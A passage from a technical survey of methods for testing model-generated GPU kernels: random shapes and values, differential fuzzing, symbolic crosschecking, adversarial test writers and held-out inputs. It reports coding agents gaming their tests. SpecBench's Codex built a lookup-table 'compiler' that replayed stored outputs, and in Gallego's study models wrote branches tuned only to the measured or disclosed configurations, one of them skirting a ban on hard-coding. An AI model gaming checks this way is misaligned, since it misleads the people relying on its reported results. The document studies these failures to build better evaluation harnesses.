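| Default mix of sizes | 71% | 0% |
| Default mix, 32-bit only | 74% | 0% |
| Default mix, 16-bit only | 74% | 2% |
| Boundary sizes: 1, 3, 7 | 78% | 0% |
| Default mix, 5% of entries replaced by NaN, infinity or 0 | 94% | 73% |
| Default mix, extreme values | 99% | 94% |

Every strategy exposed five of the ten faults, including the one in GELU, in every run. These five account for 40 of the 80 faulty runs and make the strategies look more alike than they are. In the other 40 runs, regular sizes exposed the fault 11 times, the default mix 17 times and boundary sizes 22 times.

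These percentages are shares of runs, but a harness rejects a kernel at its first failure. The default mix and the boundary sizes each caught all ten kernels within eight draws, while regular sizes missed both softmax kernels every time. The gap between 71% and 78% therefore matters much less than whether a fault appears in a quarter of the draws or can never appear.

The data type made almost no difference, probably because none of the ten faults depends on it. Sarkar planted the faults rather than collecting them from models' output, so the rates apply to these faults, not to generated kernels in general. The study did not test memory layout, because the software that passed arrays to the kernels always put them in the standard order.

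### Why regular sizes hid the softmax fault

Rows of 128, 256 and 512 entries exactly fill the power-of-two blocks of the faulty Triton softmax, so no position needs a filler value. It follows that the fault never appears at these row lengths, which eight draws alone would only weakly support.

Boundary sizes exposed this kernel's fault in five of eight draws. About two draws in three should fail, because rows of 3 and 7 entries each leave one position in the block empty, while a row of one entry fills its block. Larger rows can also expose the fault if they leave positions empty. The unit test in Triton's softmax tutorial deliberately uses an irregular matrix of 1,823 by 781. A row of 781 leaves 243 positions empty, and with that test's normally distributed values the faulty kernel's outputs would be about 16% too small.

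Even when the shape triggers the fault, the values can hide it. A row of 1,025 entries needs a block of 2,048, so the faulty kernel adds 1,023 extra 1s to the sum. If the values come from the standard normal distribution, the outputs are 38% too small. Sarkar's default draws values uniformly between −10 and 10. The largest exponentials then dominate the sum, and the outputs are only 0.09% too small, an absolute error of at most about 0.00002. This may explain why the kernel failed in only 13 of 30 draws in Sarkar's first study. If the harness used the five sizes listed above, only the rows of 3 and 7 would have failed clearly, which is two draws in five.

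Other faults need larger sizes to show up. One faulty attention kernel fails to divide its scores by √D, which makes no difference at D = 1 and little at small D. Boundary sizes exposed this kernel in two of eight draws, compared with four for the default mix. The matrix multiplication that overwrites its running total is correct when K is 1, because there is only one product to add. Sarkar lists K = 1 as a size that exposes this fault, but the first study recorded failures for K above 1, as expected. Sarkar recommends boundary sizes as the standard pass-or-fail test, but on these results it is safer to mix them with ordinary sizes, as the first study did.

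Lengths drawn uniformly from 1 to 4,096 would almost always test the softmax kernel's filler, because only 13 lengths in that range are powers of two. However, a thousand such draws have only a 22% chance of including a length of 1, so the harness has to include that length explicitly to be sure of testing it.

People who choose sizes by hand tend to choose round ones. *AutoKernel* (Jaber and Jaber, 2026) describes an optimisation loop whose harness tests matrix multiplication on eight shapes, from 128 by 128 matrices to one with 11,008 columns. Every dimension is a multiple of 128, so a faulty kernel that leaves some output cells empty unless their total number is a multiple of 1,024 would pass all eight. A separate stage covers this gap with dimensions of 1,023, 1,537 and 4,097. For a 1,023 by 1,023 output, the faulty kernel would leave one cell empty. The full check, which also covers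 three data types, extreme values and repeated runs, takes about 30 seconds of each 90-second iteration.

### Extreme values and the NaN check

The 99% in Sarkar's table is weak evidence that the strategy finds faults, because the harness also flagged 120 of the 128 correct runs. A test that fails 94% of correct code would also fail most faulty code, whatever the fault. The strategy draws from zeros, numbers close to the smallest the format can hold, numbers a tenth of the largest, a wide range around zero, and infinity or NaN. A correct kernel often returns NaN when its input contains NaN. The harness flagged the correct runs because it counted any NaN in the output as a failure, even where the reference also returned NaN.

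Sarkar acknowledges that the recorded results do not show which disagreements are real and which are these false alarms. Accepting a NaN where the reference also returns one would fix this, but Sarkar leaves that change for later work. Until then, he suggests using extreme values only to examine kernels that have already failed or that a person is reviewing.

Extreme but finite inputs can be tested without a special rule for comparing NaNs, provided the reference's result stays finite. They can also be chosen to suit the operation. Jaber and Jaber's harness tests softmax on rows of large identical numbers, which overflow if the kernel doesn't subtract the maximum, and tests normalisation kernels on rows with almost no variation, where the divisor is close to zero. *RESOLVE* (2026), a system for validating GPU kernels, chooses among ten families of distributions according to the operation.

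### What benchmarks draw now

In KernelBench v0.1, the Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab added an optional function that draws values from normal, uniform, Laplace, exponential, log-normal and other distributions. Exponential and log-normal values are always positive, and the Laplace distribution produces large values more often than the normal does. Each task uses its ordinary generator unless the user switches to this function. The lab also repaired tasks whose outputs hardly depended on their inputs, such as one that applied softmax after averaging and so always returned ones. Each task still has one shape, which the lab chose so that the task would run in 1 to 15 milliseconds.

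Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *CUDA-L1*, trained a model to write faster kernels and counted a kernel as correct if it matched the reference on 1,000 random inputs, because they considered five insufficient. Ouyang and colleagues had found that going from five inputs to a hundred changed no verdicts in their sample of 100 kernels. They can both be right, since a fault that appears in 0.3% of draws has a 1.5% chance of appearing in five draws and a 95% chance of appearing in a thousand. But Li and colleagues worked on KernelBench's tasks and told the model to keep the batch size and dimensions of the reference, so the thousand inputs did not test other shapes.

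Newer benchmarks take a range of shapes from real models. *KernelShift* has 1,582 test settings for 99 kernels, an average of 16 each. It generates input values from each setting's identifier, so every evaluation of a setting uses the same ones. This makes results reproducible, but repeating a test adds no new inputs.

*FastKernels* (2026) records the shapes that operations receive while real models run. Half of the operations had at most seven distinct cases, few enough to test them all. Others, such as RMSNorm and some forms of attention, had thousands, because their shapes depend on the number of tokens (pieces of text) that the model is processing. By default the benchmark keeps five cases per operation: the smallest, the median, the largest and the two most frequent of the rest. This is a sensible sample for measuring speed, but for operations with thousands of cases it leaves out nearly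 all the lengths that occur in use. That weakens it as a test of correctness, because a fault like the one in the softmax kernel can depend on the exact length.

### Generated kernels on new inputs

Sarkar planted the faults, but audits of kernels written by models have found the same weaknesses. Shah and Shrestha audited 2,638 accepted kernels, and 23.6% failed when the input values were varied to include random numbers, zeros, and very large and very small numbers. One RMSNorm kernel returned NaN for an input of a million. 18.1% of kernels failed on new shapes and 11.3% on 16-bit data types. Each percentage excludes kernels to which the check did not apply.

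Shah and Shrestha also tested 213 kernels from an archive published by Sakana AI. New shapes broke 37 kernels, and new values broke only one. All 213 failed some check, mainly because they accept only 32-bit numbers by design, and Shah and Shrestha set those failures aside.

Zhu and colleagues tested kernels from the same Sakana AI project a year earlier and concluded that KernelBench's test overstated the share of correct kernels by 31 percentage points. They took three generated kernels for each single-operation task, asked the language model o3-mini to look for flaws and write a test for each flaw, checked the tests by hand, and ran them on all the project's kernels. The tests could use shapes and memory layouts that KernelBench doesn't cover. Because o3-mini wrote them after reading some of the kernels, they were probably better at finding faults than random draws would be, so the 31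 points don't measure the gain from randomising shapes.

The example Zhu and colleagues print also raises a question about their individual verdicts. They say this layer-normalisation kernel reads uninitialised memory when a row has fewer entries than there are threads. But in the printed code, every thread first stores a partial sum, which is zero if it had no entries to add, so a short row alone should do no harm. The kernel would go wrong if the number of threads were not a power of two, because it combines the sums by repeatedly halving their number and would drop one whenever the number to be halved was odd.

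Whether a failure at a new shape makes a kernel incorrect depends on the task. KernelBench deliberately allows kernels that work at only one shape, so some of the kernels behind the 31 points met their task's requirements. The same caveat applies to Shah and Shrestha's 18.1%. Both figures measure how often the usual test would mislead someone who planned to use a kernel at other shapes. They don't measure how often the test gives the wrong result for a kernel at the shape it was written for.

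Failures are much rarer among kernels that have already passed tests at several sizes. *CompoundingKernel* (2026) describes a search that retests each new best kernel on new combinations of sizes, on sizes outside the benchmark, including larger ones, and on extreme or structured values. Of the kernels it retested, 95.9% passed and 1.8% failed outright. These figures come from a different benchmark and cover only the best kernel at each point in a search, so they do not measure how much the earlier tests helped.

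## Inputs built to make the candidate fail

Random testing draws its inputs without regard to the candidate. A tester can instead use the results of earlier tests, or the candidate's code, to choose adversarial inputs, which are likely to make the candidate disagree with the reference.

### Keeping inputs that cause new behaviour

A fuzzer automatically generates large numbers of test inputs and runs the program on them. Most modern fuzzers measure coverage, meaning which branches of the code the inputs have reached. They keep a collection of inputs, change one at random, and add the result to the collection if it reaches a new branch. This works well for finding crashes in one program, but a disagreement between two programs may depend on a combination of branches.

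*NEZHA* (Petsios, Tang and colleagues, 2017) describes a fuzzer that keeps an input if it produces a new combination of behaviour across the programs under test. The paper gives the example of two programs that check a file's version number. Program A rejects odd numbers, then anything outside 1 to 7. Program B rejects anything outside 3 to 7, then odd numbers, so only A accepts version 2.

Suppose the fuzzer starts with 7, 0 and 1. On 7, both programs stop at the check for odd numbers. On 0, both stop at the range check. On 1, A stops at the odd check and B at the range check. Each program has taken that branch before, so a fuzzer that measures only coverage discards 1. NEZHA keeps it because the two branches have never occurred together, and adding 1 to it gives 2. (A and B return different error codes for 1, so a harness that compared exact outputs would already have a counterexample.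 NEZHA reports a disagreement only when one program accepts an input and another rejects it.)

NEZHA can describe a combination by how many branches each program took, by which branches it took, or by the outputs alone, which requires no access to the code. Petsios and colleagues found 778 distinct disagreements, 764 of them among six libraries that check websites' security certificates. On certificates, NEZHA found about six times as many disagreements per input as AFL, a widely used coverage-guided fuzzer. *The HTTP Garden* (2024) later found differences in how web servers read requests by using NEZHA's record of which branches each program took.

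Numerical kernels are harder to test this way. Almost every input produces new numbers, so a new output doesn't show that an input is interesting. The branches taken may not show it either. The softmax kernel with the wrong filler value runs the same instructions on a row of three as on a row of four, but only the row of three gives a wrong answer.

### Searching for the largest error

An advantage of numerical outputs is that a harness can measure how far the candidate's result is from the reference's. That distance can guide a search for the input with the largest error, even while every input tried so far is within the tolerance.

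The STOKE project took this approach in *Stochastic optimization of floating-point programs with tunable precision* (2014), which extends its search for faster machine code to programs that give up some accuracy. The search found versions of routines from Intel's handwritten numerical library that ran up to six times as fast, and sped up a ray tracer and a physical simulation by more than 30%. These programs are meant to differ from their references, so the tester needs to know how far they can differ. STOKE starts from an input, changes it at random and runs both programs on the result. It moves to the new input if the error has grown, and sometimes if it has shrunk, so that it can escape a local maximum and find a larger error.

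The faulty softmax kernel shows why this can work. If a row contains three copies of the number *x*, the error in each output is

$$\frac{1}{3\,(1+3e^{x})}$$

At *x* = 10 the error is 0.000005, well within KernelBench's allowance of about 0.00013 for an output of 1/3. It rises to 0.00004 at *x* = 8 and 0.00028 at *x* = 6, where the kernel fails. The kernel passes at both *x* = 10 and *x* = 8, so a search has to measure the error to detect that this step brings it closer to a failing input.

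On a row of four values, the only error is rounding, whatever the values are, so the search must be able to change the row's length as well as its values. For rows of zeros, the kernel's outputs are too small by 2.3% at a length of 1,000, by 12% at 900 and by almost 50% at 513. A search that measures relative error could follow this trend. It might still stop at a minor peak, so the largest error it finds is only a lower bound on the true maximum.

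### Solving for a disagreement

Symbolic execution runs a program on symbols instead of numbers. When the program reaches a test such as "if (x == 3)", the tool follows both branches and records that *x* is 3 on one and not 3 on the other. Each complete path then has a list of conditions on the input and a formula for the output. To compare two programs, the tool runs both on the same symbols. It then uses a constraint solver, a program that looks for values satisfying a set of conditions, to check whether any input makes their outputs differ.

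Collingbourne, Cadar and Kelly applied the method to fast numerical code in *Symbolic Crosschecking of Floating-Point and SIMD Code* (2011). They compared 51 routines from OpenCV, a computer vision library, with the library's ordinary versions. The 51 routines use single instructions that process several numbers at once. They proved that the two versions agree on all images up to a certain size for 41 routines, and found inconsistencies for the other ten.

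The solvers of the time could not handle most floating-point arithmetic, so the tool checks whether both formulas perform essentially the same operations. This is much stricter than allowing a tolerance, since adding the same numbers in a different order counts as a mismatch. It also prevents the tool from supplying a failing input in most cases, as Collingbourne, Cadar and Kelly (2014) acknowledge in *Symbolic Crosschecking of Data-Parallel Floating-Point Code*. The tool prints the two formulas, and a person has to work out where they differ.

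In one routine, the two versions differed in how they round numbers to 16-bit integers. The ordinary version rounds directly, while the fast one subtracts 32,768, rounds, and adds 32,768 back. For the smallest 32-bit number above 0.5, the ordinary version returns 1. In the fast version, the subtraction gives exactly −32,767.5, because the excess over 0.5 is too small to be kept in the result. The processor rounds this tie to the even number, −32,768, so adding 32,768 back gives 0. Random testing could also find this fault, because about one in a thousand numbers spread evenly between 0 and 100 is close enough to halfway between two integers to trigger it.

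The tool found each of the ten mismatches in under 30 seconds, but not all of them mattered to the library's developers. Some routines differed only when the input contained NaN, and a developer said they had never expected NaN there. With NaN excluded, the tool proved those routines equivalent on images up to 15 by 15 pixels. At 16 by 16 it reported another mismatch, which Collingbourne and colleagues did not investigate. Each image size needs its own analysis, so this method can also miss a fault that appears only at a size nobody tried.

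### Fuzzers for GPU code

Ordinary fuzzers get little information from a GPU kernel. According to *Hunting CUDA Bugs at Scale with cuFuzz*, AFL++, the leading coverage-guided fuzzer, doesn't support CUDA programs and can track only the branches that run on the CPU. A separate project, *CuFuzz* (2026), translates the whole GPU program into a CPU program so that existing fuzzers work normally on it. *CuFuzz* found 122 distinct issues: 15 crashes in kernels, 40 crashes in the surrounding CPU code and 67 programs that hung.

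Li, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *GPU-Fuzz*, use a constraint solver to choose configurations. Over about a month, two of them worked through the documentation of 13 kinds of operation and wrote down 45 rules for valid parameters. For a convolution, which slides a small window of *K* positions over the input, one rule relates the input and output sizes:

$$H_{\text{out}} = \frac{H_{\text{in}} + 2P - D(K-1) - 1}{S} + 1$$

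Here *P* is the padding at each edge, *D* is the spacing between the window's positions and *S* is the length of each step. The solver finds values that satisfy all the rules. GPU-Fuzz then excludes one of those values and runs the solver again, to move the search into untried parts of the parameter space. It runs each configuration in PyTorch, TensorFlow and PaddlePaddle while an Nvidia tool checks every memory access.

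This exposed 13 previously unknown bugs. Seven were invalid memory accesses, and five of those corrupted memory without an error message. One of the paper's examples has PyTorch pool a 40 by 40 by 40 array into an output with 67,108,607 columns. The output has about 2.7 billion cells, more than a signed 32-bit integer can represent, and a person choosing typical sizes would be unlikely to try one that large.

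In four-hour runs on PyTorch, GPU-Fuzz reported an average of 106 bugs, 26 of them memory errors. NNSmith, an older fuzzer that generates whole neural networks, reported 296, mostly numerical mismatches. These counts presumably include repeats of the same bug. The two tools target different kinds of bugs, and a harness with a reference can check for both by comparing outputs on the solver's configurations while the memory checker runs. The comparison is needed to catch the softmax kernel's wrong filler value, which doesn't cause an invalid memory access.

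### Reading the candidate's code

A tester who can read the candidate's code may not need to search for a failing input. From the block length and filler value in the softmax kernel's code, the tester can see that the shortest row with a leftover position has three entries. The extra 1 in the sum matters most when the real terms are small, so the tester chooses a row of three −10s. The reference returns 1/3 for each entry and the candidate returns about 0.00005, so the candidate fails under any sensible tolerance.

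The same reasoning gives an input that exposes the fault at the shape of KernelBench's softmax task. If one entry in a row of 393,216 is 0 and all the others are −20, the reference returns 0.999 for that entry and the candidate returns 0.0000076. The tolerance hides the fault for all values in the task's own range of 0 to 1, so the tester has to know whether users will ever supply values outside it.

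Language models can do this kind of reading for many candidates. Zhu and colleagues, for example, used o3-mini to test Sakana AI's kernels. *DiffSpec* (2024) gave a model the specification and the source code of several implementations of eBPF, a system for running small programs safely inside an operating system. The implementations behaved differently on 1,901 of the resulting tests, compared with 4, 27 and 75 for three simpler methods. Some of those differences are legitimate, because the implementations offer different helper functions. The team found four bugs from a sample of 200 tests.

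### Training a test writer against a code writer

*Code-A1* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) trains one language model to write code and another to write tests that make it fail. For each programming problem, the code writer produces several solutions. The test writer reads a solution and writes five tests, each with an input and the answer it expects. The system then checks the tests against a trusted solution. If an input is valid but the expected answer is wrong, the system keeps the input and replaces the answer with the trusted solution's.

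The code writer's reward is the share of tests its solution passes, so the test writer has to be rewarded for making that share small. But a model rewarded only for failures might produce nonsense, so its reward is

$$R = \alpha V + (1-\alpha)A$$

where *V* is the share of its tests that are valid and *A* measures their difficulty. The system also keeps a "Mistake Book" of tests that earlier solutions to the same problem failed. Once this has entries,

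$$A = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(P_{\text{old}} - P_{\text{new}} + 1)$$

where *P*<sub>old</sub> and *P*<sub>new</sub> are the shares of the old and new tests that the solution passes. If it passes 90% of the old tests and 60% of the new ones, *A* is 0.65. If the new tests are no harder than the old ones, *A* is 0.5. Wang and colleagues set α to 0.5. Rewarding difficulty alone made training unstable, and rewarding validity alone led to trivial tests.

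In one example, the task was to take an array and list all sets of three of its numbers that add up to zero. The code writer's solution passed the human-written tests, but the test writer learned to try arrays with many repeats, such as −2, 1, 1, 1, 1, which exposed a mistake in handling duplicates.

The effect on code quality was modest. On three benchmarks, the smallest model's average score rose from 51.2% to 57.0%, compared with 56.2% when it trained on human-written tests. For the largest model, the corresponding scores were 70.7% and 70.4%. Further experiments with the smallest model show which parts of the design mattered:

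| Training set-up | Code score | Test accuracy | Planted faults caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 57.0% | 27.1% | 26.4% |
| Test writer doesn't predict answers | 56.6% | 11.2% | 21.7% |
| Test writer can't read the solution | 55.0% | 23.8% | 23.5% |
| No Mistake Book | 55.8% | 25.5% | 27.4% |

Optimised code comes with a reference that can supply every answer, so the test writer only has to produce inputs. The set-up without predicted answers is the closest match, and it lowered the code writer's score by less than half a point. The large drop in test accuracy matters little here, because it measures whether the model predicts the right answers. The fall in planted faults caught is more worrying, although writing wrong answers may also lower a model's score on that measure.

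Reading the solution had a larger effect, about two points, and a harness can offer the same access to a candidate's code. It can also keep a version of the Mistake Book. Code-A1 removes a test once the current solutions pass it, but a harness should keep every counterexample because a later candidate may repeat the mistake.

*ACE* (Huang, Yu and Wei, 2026) has no trusted solution to supply the expected outputs for new inputs. One model writes 16 programs and 16 test inputs for each problem. A program fails an input if it crashes or runs out of time, and the system does not check its output. The model learns to prefer inputs that make some programs fail and others succeed. An input is too easy if every program succeeds, and the system discards it if every program fails, because it may be invalid. *ACE* still uses the problems' original tests, which have expected outputs, to choose which programs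 to train on.

After five rounds, a four-billion-parameter model solved 46.7% of CodeContests problems on the first attempt, up from 41.7%. Its scores on two other benchmarks rose from 25.6% to 35.8% and from 32.4% to 37.5%.

ACE's criterion for failure would be too weak for optimised code, because the faulty softmax kernel neither crashes nor hangs when it returns 1/4 instead of 1/3. With a reference, the harness can compare the kernel's output with the reference's. It can also keep inputs on which every candidate fails, provided the task allows them. These may be the most useful inputs because they can reveal a mistake the candidates share.

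### A fault at one exact value

Suppose a candidate takes a 64-bit integer and returns the right answer unless the integer equals one particular constant. A uniformly random input has a 1 in 2<sup>64</sup> chance of equalling that constant. At a million random tests a second, finding the failure would take about 585,000 years on average.

Most of the methods above do no better. Every input except the constant takes the same branch, so neither ordinary coverage nor NEZHA's combinations distinguish a near miss from a distant one. A search for the largest error measures no error until it tries the constant. *Adaptive and AI-Augmented Security Testing* (2026) describes NEUZZ, a fuzzer that trains a neural network to predict which branches an input will reach and uses the network's smooth predictions to decide which bytes to change. NEUZZ reached more code than AFL on twelve real programs, but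 here the network would have no examples of inputs that take the rare branch to learn from.

Symbolic execution reaches the fault easily. It treats the comparison as it treated "x == 3", and the solver returns the constant. A person or model reading the code can copy the constant into a test, and so can a fuzzer that collects constants from the program. Splitting the comparison into eight one-byte comparisons also helps, because each correct byte then reaches a new branch. A fuzzer that tries the bytes in turn then needs at most 2,048 attempts.

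All of these depend on the constant being visible. If the candidate instead hashes its input with a cryptographic function and compares the result with a constant, the solver would have to reverse the hash, which such functions are designed to prevent. A reviewer could still see the suspicious branch in the code and reject the candidate without an input that triggers it.

Optimised code often has a fast path for one exact size, which is an innocent version of this problem. If the code checks for rows of 4,096 entries, the tester should try 4,095, 4,096 and 4,097 so that both paths run.

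### Returning failures to the searcher

A counterexample can also help the searcher write a better candidate. In counterexample-guided synthesis, the searcher proposes a program that is correct on all the inputs collected so far, and a checker looks for an input on which it fails. If the checker finds one, it adds that input to the collection and the searcher tries again. Otherwise, the loop ends. STOKE's original system worked this way, with a theorem prover as the checker. If a fuzzer replaces the prover, the final program may still have faults, because the fuzzer can stop without finding an input that exposes them.

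Each counterexample rules out at least the program that failed, so a search through a finite set of programs must eventually stop. But the search may take a long time if the searcher repairs only the case it was shown. If a row of three values fails, the searcher could add a special case for rows of three to the softmax kernel and keep the wrong filler. The checker would then find a failing row of five, and after another such repair, a failing row of six. The searcher needs to learn the more general rule that the filler must add nothing to the sum.

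Jha, Ghosh and Ganesh (2026), in *Towards Certificate-Driven Software Porting*, built a search that tries to draw lessons from failed candidates and enforce them. They used it to translate two functions from Geant4, a toolkit for simulating particles, from CPU code to CUDA. One computes how a photon scatters off an electron, and the other divides energy and motion among the fragments of an atomic nucleus. When a candidate fails, the system writes a certificate that records which choices conflicted, which requirement they broke, and the evidence. It checks each proposed restriction before applying it to later candidates.

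The prompt includes the certificates, but the system doesn't rely on the language model to follow them. If a new proposal repeats a forbidden combination, separate code rejects or repairs it while keeping the compatible changes. The idea comes from solvers for logic problems, which derive a new rule from each dead end to avoid reaching it again.

Jha and colleagues tested the effect of certificates in a smaller search over execution settings, using the same correctness checks with and without them:

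| | Without certificates | With certificates |
|---|---|---|
| Proposals that passed | 55% | 90% |
| Passed and raised throughput by over 10% | 50% | 80% |
| Passed and raised throughput by over 20% | 30% | 35% |
| Best throughput gain on withheld inputs | 66.5% | 68.6% |
| Cost of model calls | $0.0535 | $0.0782 |

The search with certificates wasted fewer proposals. It cost more in total but 10.7% less per passing proposal. The best result was hardly any faster. The experiment may also have been very small, since every share of proposals is a multiple of 5%, which would fit as few as 20 proposals in each arm.

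The rise from 55% to 90% measures how much better the search became at passing its checks. The checks were the same, so the rise doesn't show that a passing candidate was more likely to be correct on other inputs. Returning a failure also gives the search information about the tests, and a later section works out the statistical effect. Jha and colleagues therefore kept separate test suites and did not return their results to the search. These suites used other workload sizes, new random-number sequences and inputs close to the points where rounding could change a decision.

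## Held-out inputs and candidates specialised to the measured ones

Jha and colleagues kept some test suites out of their search because a search can fit its candidates to whatever the harness measures. A held-out input is an input or configuration whose result the searcher never receives during the search. After the search ends, the tester runs the chosen candidate on it to see whether the measured results carry over to inputs that did not influence the choice.

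Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, report an extreme case of fitting. They gave coding agents 30 large programming tasks, each with a written specification and a visible test suite, and held out a second suite. When the task was to write a C compiler, OpenAI's agent Codex ran the visible test programs through GCC and stored the outputs in a 2,900-line hash table. Its "compiler" looked up each program in the table and produced code that printed the stored output. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a genuine compiler of 7,900 lines that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. The search kept the hash table because it had the higher visible score.

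The lookup table worked only because the visible tests never changed. It would fail if the harness drew new arrays for every run. But the harness may still use the same shape, data type and range of values every time, and a candidate can exploit those.

Zhao and colleagues found few deliberate exploits like this one. More often, an agent wrote features that worked separately but failed when combined. One SQL database passed every visible test but only 35% of the held-out ones. The held-out tests are harder because they combine features that the visible tests cover one at a time, so a gap between the two scores doesn't prove that the agent fitted its program to the visible tests. When Zhao and colleagues added combined tests to the visible suite, the gap fell from 35 percentage points to 9 on the database task but grew by 25 percentage points on the compiler task.

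### Legitimate and illegitimate specialisation

Specialisation means shaping a candidate to the measured inputs in a way that makes it slower or wrong on others. Whether this is acceptable depends on the promised domain, the set of inputs the candidate is supposed to handle.

For example, Zhang and colleagues show a GPT-5.5 kernel for a KernelBench task that applies a chain of operations to 64 channels of data. Because the main loop's limit of 64 is fixed at compile time, the compiler can write out all 64 steps and keep the intermediate values in registers, the GPU's fastest memory. The kernel runs 2.2 times as fast as PyTorch. Given 65 channels, it would silently skip the last one, but the task always supplies 64, so the specialisation is legitimate. In a library that accepts any number of channels, the same code would be a bug unless a check at the start sent larger inputs to a general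 version.

A promise can cover speed as well as correctness. A candidate may give the right answer throughout its promised domain but be fast only on the configurations that the harness measured. Users with other configurations would get a program slower than the one it replaced, and a test that only compares outputs would not detect this.

### Gallego's experiment

*Gaming Without an Attacker* (Gallego, 2026) reports how often a search produces candidates specialised to the measured inputs when nobody asks it to. The experiment used two suites of tasks in Metal, Apple's language for GPU programs. Metal-Sci has ten tasks from scientific computing, such as Fourier transforms and fluid simulation, and Metal-ZK has 12 from cryptography. Each kernel receives its sizes and other parameters when it runs, and the instructions for the cryptographic tasks require it to handle them generally. The kernels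 are therefore supposed to work on more configurations than the few in the tests.

The models were Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5. In each round, the model received the best kernel so far and the latest results, and proposed a new version. The harness ran the new version on the measured configurations, usually three, and expressed its speed on each as a fraction of what the hardware could sustain. The score was the geometric mean of these fractions, or zero if any output was wrong. The loop kept whichever kernel scored higher, and stopped after 10 to 15 rounds. The harness ran the final kernel on one held-out configuration only after the loop had stopped. This configuration had a different size, different parameters or differently distributed data.

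Of 65 completed runs, 53 ended with a kernel at least 5% faster than the starting one on the measured configurations. On the held-out configuration, 37 of those 53 kernels were still correct and at least 5% faster.

Two of the 16 gave wrong outputs. The other 14 were correct, but ten of them ran slower than the starting kernel and four ran at about the same speed. Eight of the ten were slower by 3% to 12%, and the other two ran at 34% and 23% of the starting kernel's speed. Most of the 30% of gains that Gallego reports as failing to transfer therefore failed on speed. Wrong outputs accounted for 2 in 53, or about 4%.

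### Four ways to fail

Gallego examined the code behind each failure and sorted the mechanisms into four failure modes. Two of the 16 cases fit none of them, because nothing was wrong with the kernel. In one, a wave simulation, the starting kernel already ran at 97% of the hardware's limit at the held-out size, so no replacement could be much faster.

| Mode | Cases among the 16 | Example | Measured speed-up | Held-out speed-up |
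|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: only the measured case is tuned | 9 | Sumcheck, Opus 4.7 | 8.14 | 0.90 |
| B: an unmeasured branch is wrong | 2 | Lookup argument, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.5 | Wrong output |
| C: a branch for a disclosed held-out case | 0 | Keccak hash, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10.4 | 15.7 |
| D: a method that suits only the measured data | 3 | Bucket sums, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.87 | 1.02 |

The sumcheck task is a step in a cryptographic proof that multiplies values from *d* tables. Every measured configuration had *d* = 2, and the held-out one had *d* = 3. Opus 4.7 put a hand-tuned calculation inside an `if (d == 2u)` branch and left a slow general loop for every other value. The instructions had forbidden hard-coding such parameters as constants. The kernel met this rule because it read *d* at run time and then branched on its value.

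A kernel can have the same weakness without any such branch. In another mode A case, Opus 4.7 rewrote a multiplication routine around a private 16-entry table for each thread. The measured configurations used the routine three times in each thread. The held-out configuration used it 15 times, which needed more registers than a thread has, so the GPU moved values to slower memory. This is the kernel that fell to 34% of the starting speed. Searching the code for branches that check parameter values would not have found the problem.

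The lookup-argument task does arithmetic modulo a prime. The kernel has to support two primes, but all measured configurations used the same one. Division is slow, so Gemini's code for the other prime multiplies by a precomputed reciprocal, scaled up to a whole number of about 9.2 billion. Gemini's reciprocal was too large by 5, which makes the quotient one too large for about a quarter of random products.

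A single test with that prime would almost certainly have exposed the error, but the search never included one. GPT-5.5 wrote the same branch with the right constant, and its kernel ran 27 times as fast as the starting kernel on the held-out configuration. The other kernel with wrong outputs, a statistical sampler by Opus 4.7, had versions for 8, 16 and 32 dimensions and used the 32-dimension version for every other size, including the held-out configuration's 24.

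Mode C arose because the instructions mistakenly named the held-out configuration in three tasks. For the Keccak hash, Gemini wrote a fast path that begins `if (msg_bytes == 32 && rate_bytes == 168 && out_bytes == 256)`, which matches the held-out configuration exactly. Four kernels had a branch of this kind, and all four passed the held-out test. They count among the 37 successes, so the success rate partly measures how well the models copied from the instructions.

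The bucket task adds up the points that fall into each numbered bucket. The measured data spread the points evenly, while the held-out data put about 38% of them in one bucket. Gemini's kernel gives the right answer on both. It assigns each bucket to one thread, which adds that bucket's points one after another. Each thread has about one point to add at a time when the data are even, but on the held-out data the other threads have to wait for the one with the crowded bucket.

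Eight of the nine mode A kernels were correct but slower than the starting kernel on the held-out configuration. Gallego therefore recommends measuring speed as well as correctness there.

### Removing the held-out configuration from the prompt

To find out whether the disclosures caused the mode C branches, Gallego reran the three affected tasks with all three models, once with the original instructions and once with the held-out configuration removed from them. With the original instructions, four of the nine kernels had a branch written for the held-out configuration. All four branches disappeared when the instructions no longer named it, but a new one appeared in GPT-5.5's kernel for a chain of hashes. The held-out width there, 32 bytes, is a published standard that the model could have used without being told. That kernel had well-tuned code for every width and ran about 21 times as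 fast as the starting kernel.

Removing the disclosure did not lower the overall success rate, which was seven of nine with it and eight of nine without. Gallego draws attention to one drop, on a transform from the Kyber encryption scheme. The measured configurations use arithmetic modulo 3,329 and the held-out one uses 8,380,417. The held-out speed-ups were:

| Model | Modulus disclosed | Modulus removed |
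|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | Wrong output | 2.29 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.54 | 2.17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2.31 | 0.68 |

Gallego concludes that the disclosure had hidden GPT-5.5's failure to generalise. But the other two models' results moved in the opposite direction, and with one run per condition, chance could explain all three changes. The disappearance of the branches is stronger evidence, because a model is unlikely to write a test for an obscure constant it hasn't been shown.

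The whole study has the same limitation, with one run for each combination of task and model, all on a single Apple M1 Pro chip. Gallego repeated three of the runs. In one, the sumcheck kernel was again about 11% slower than the starting kernel on the held-out configuration, though for a different reason. In another, the model found no faster kernel, and the third gave nearly the same result. Even if the 53 gains were independent, two wrong kernels among them would be compatible with a true rate from about 1% to 13%. The sorting into modes is also partly a matter of judgement. A language model did it, and a second one agreed on 15 of 21 cases.

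The results suggest that a held-out configuration should be hard to anticipate. GPT-5.5's kernels for two simulations had fast paths for grid widths such as 256 and 1,024, and the held-out widths of 192 and 1,536 exposed these fast paths because neither is a power of two. If the held-out value comes from a short public list, a model can write a branch for every entry. Gallego proves a version of this rule and bounds how far a search can inflate its score, as a later section explains.

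### New values at the measured shape

Zhang and colleagues held out input values instead of configurations. Their harness tests each KernelBench kernel on the usual random inputs, then on the same inputs multiplied by 3, by 0.01 and by −1, keeping the shapes fixed. The kernel must pass all four tests, and the model writes the code without access to the three scaled sets.

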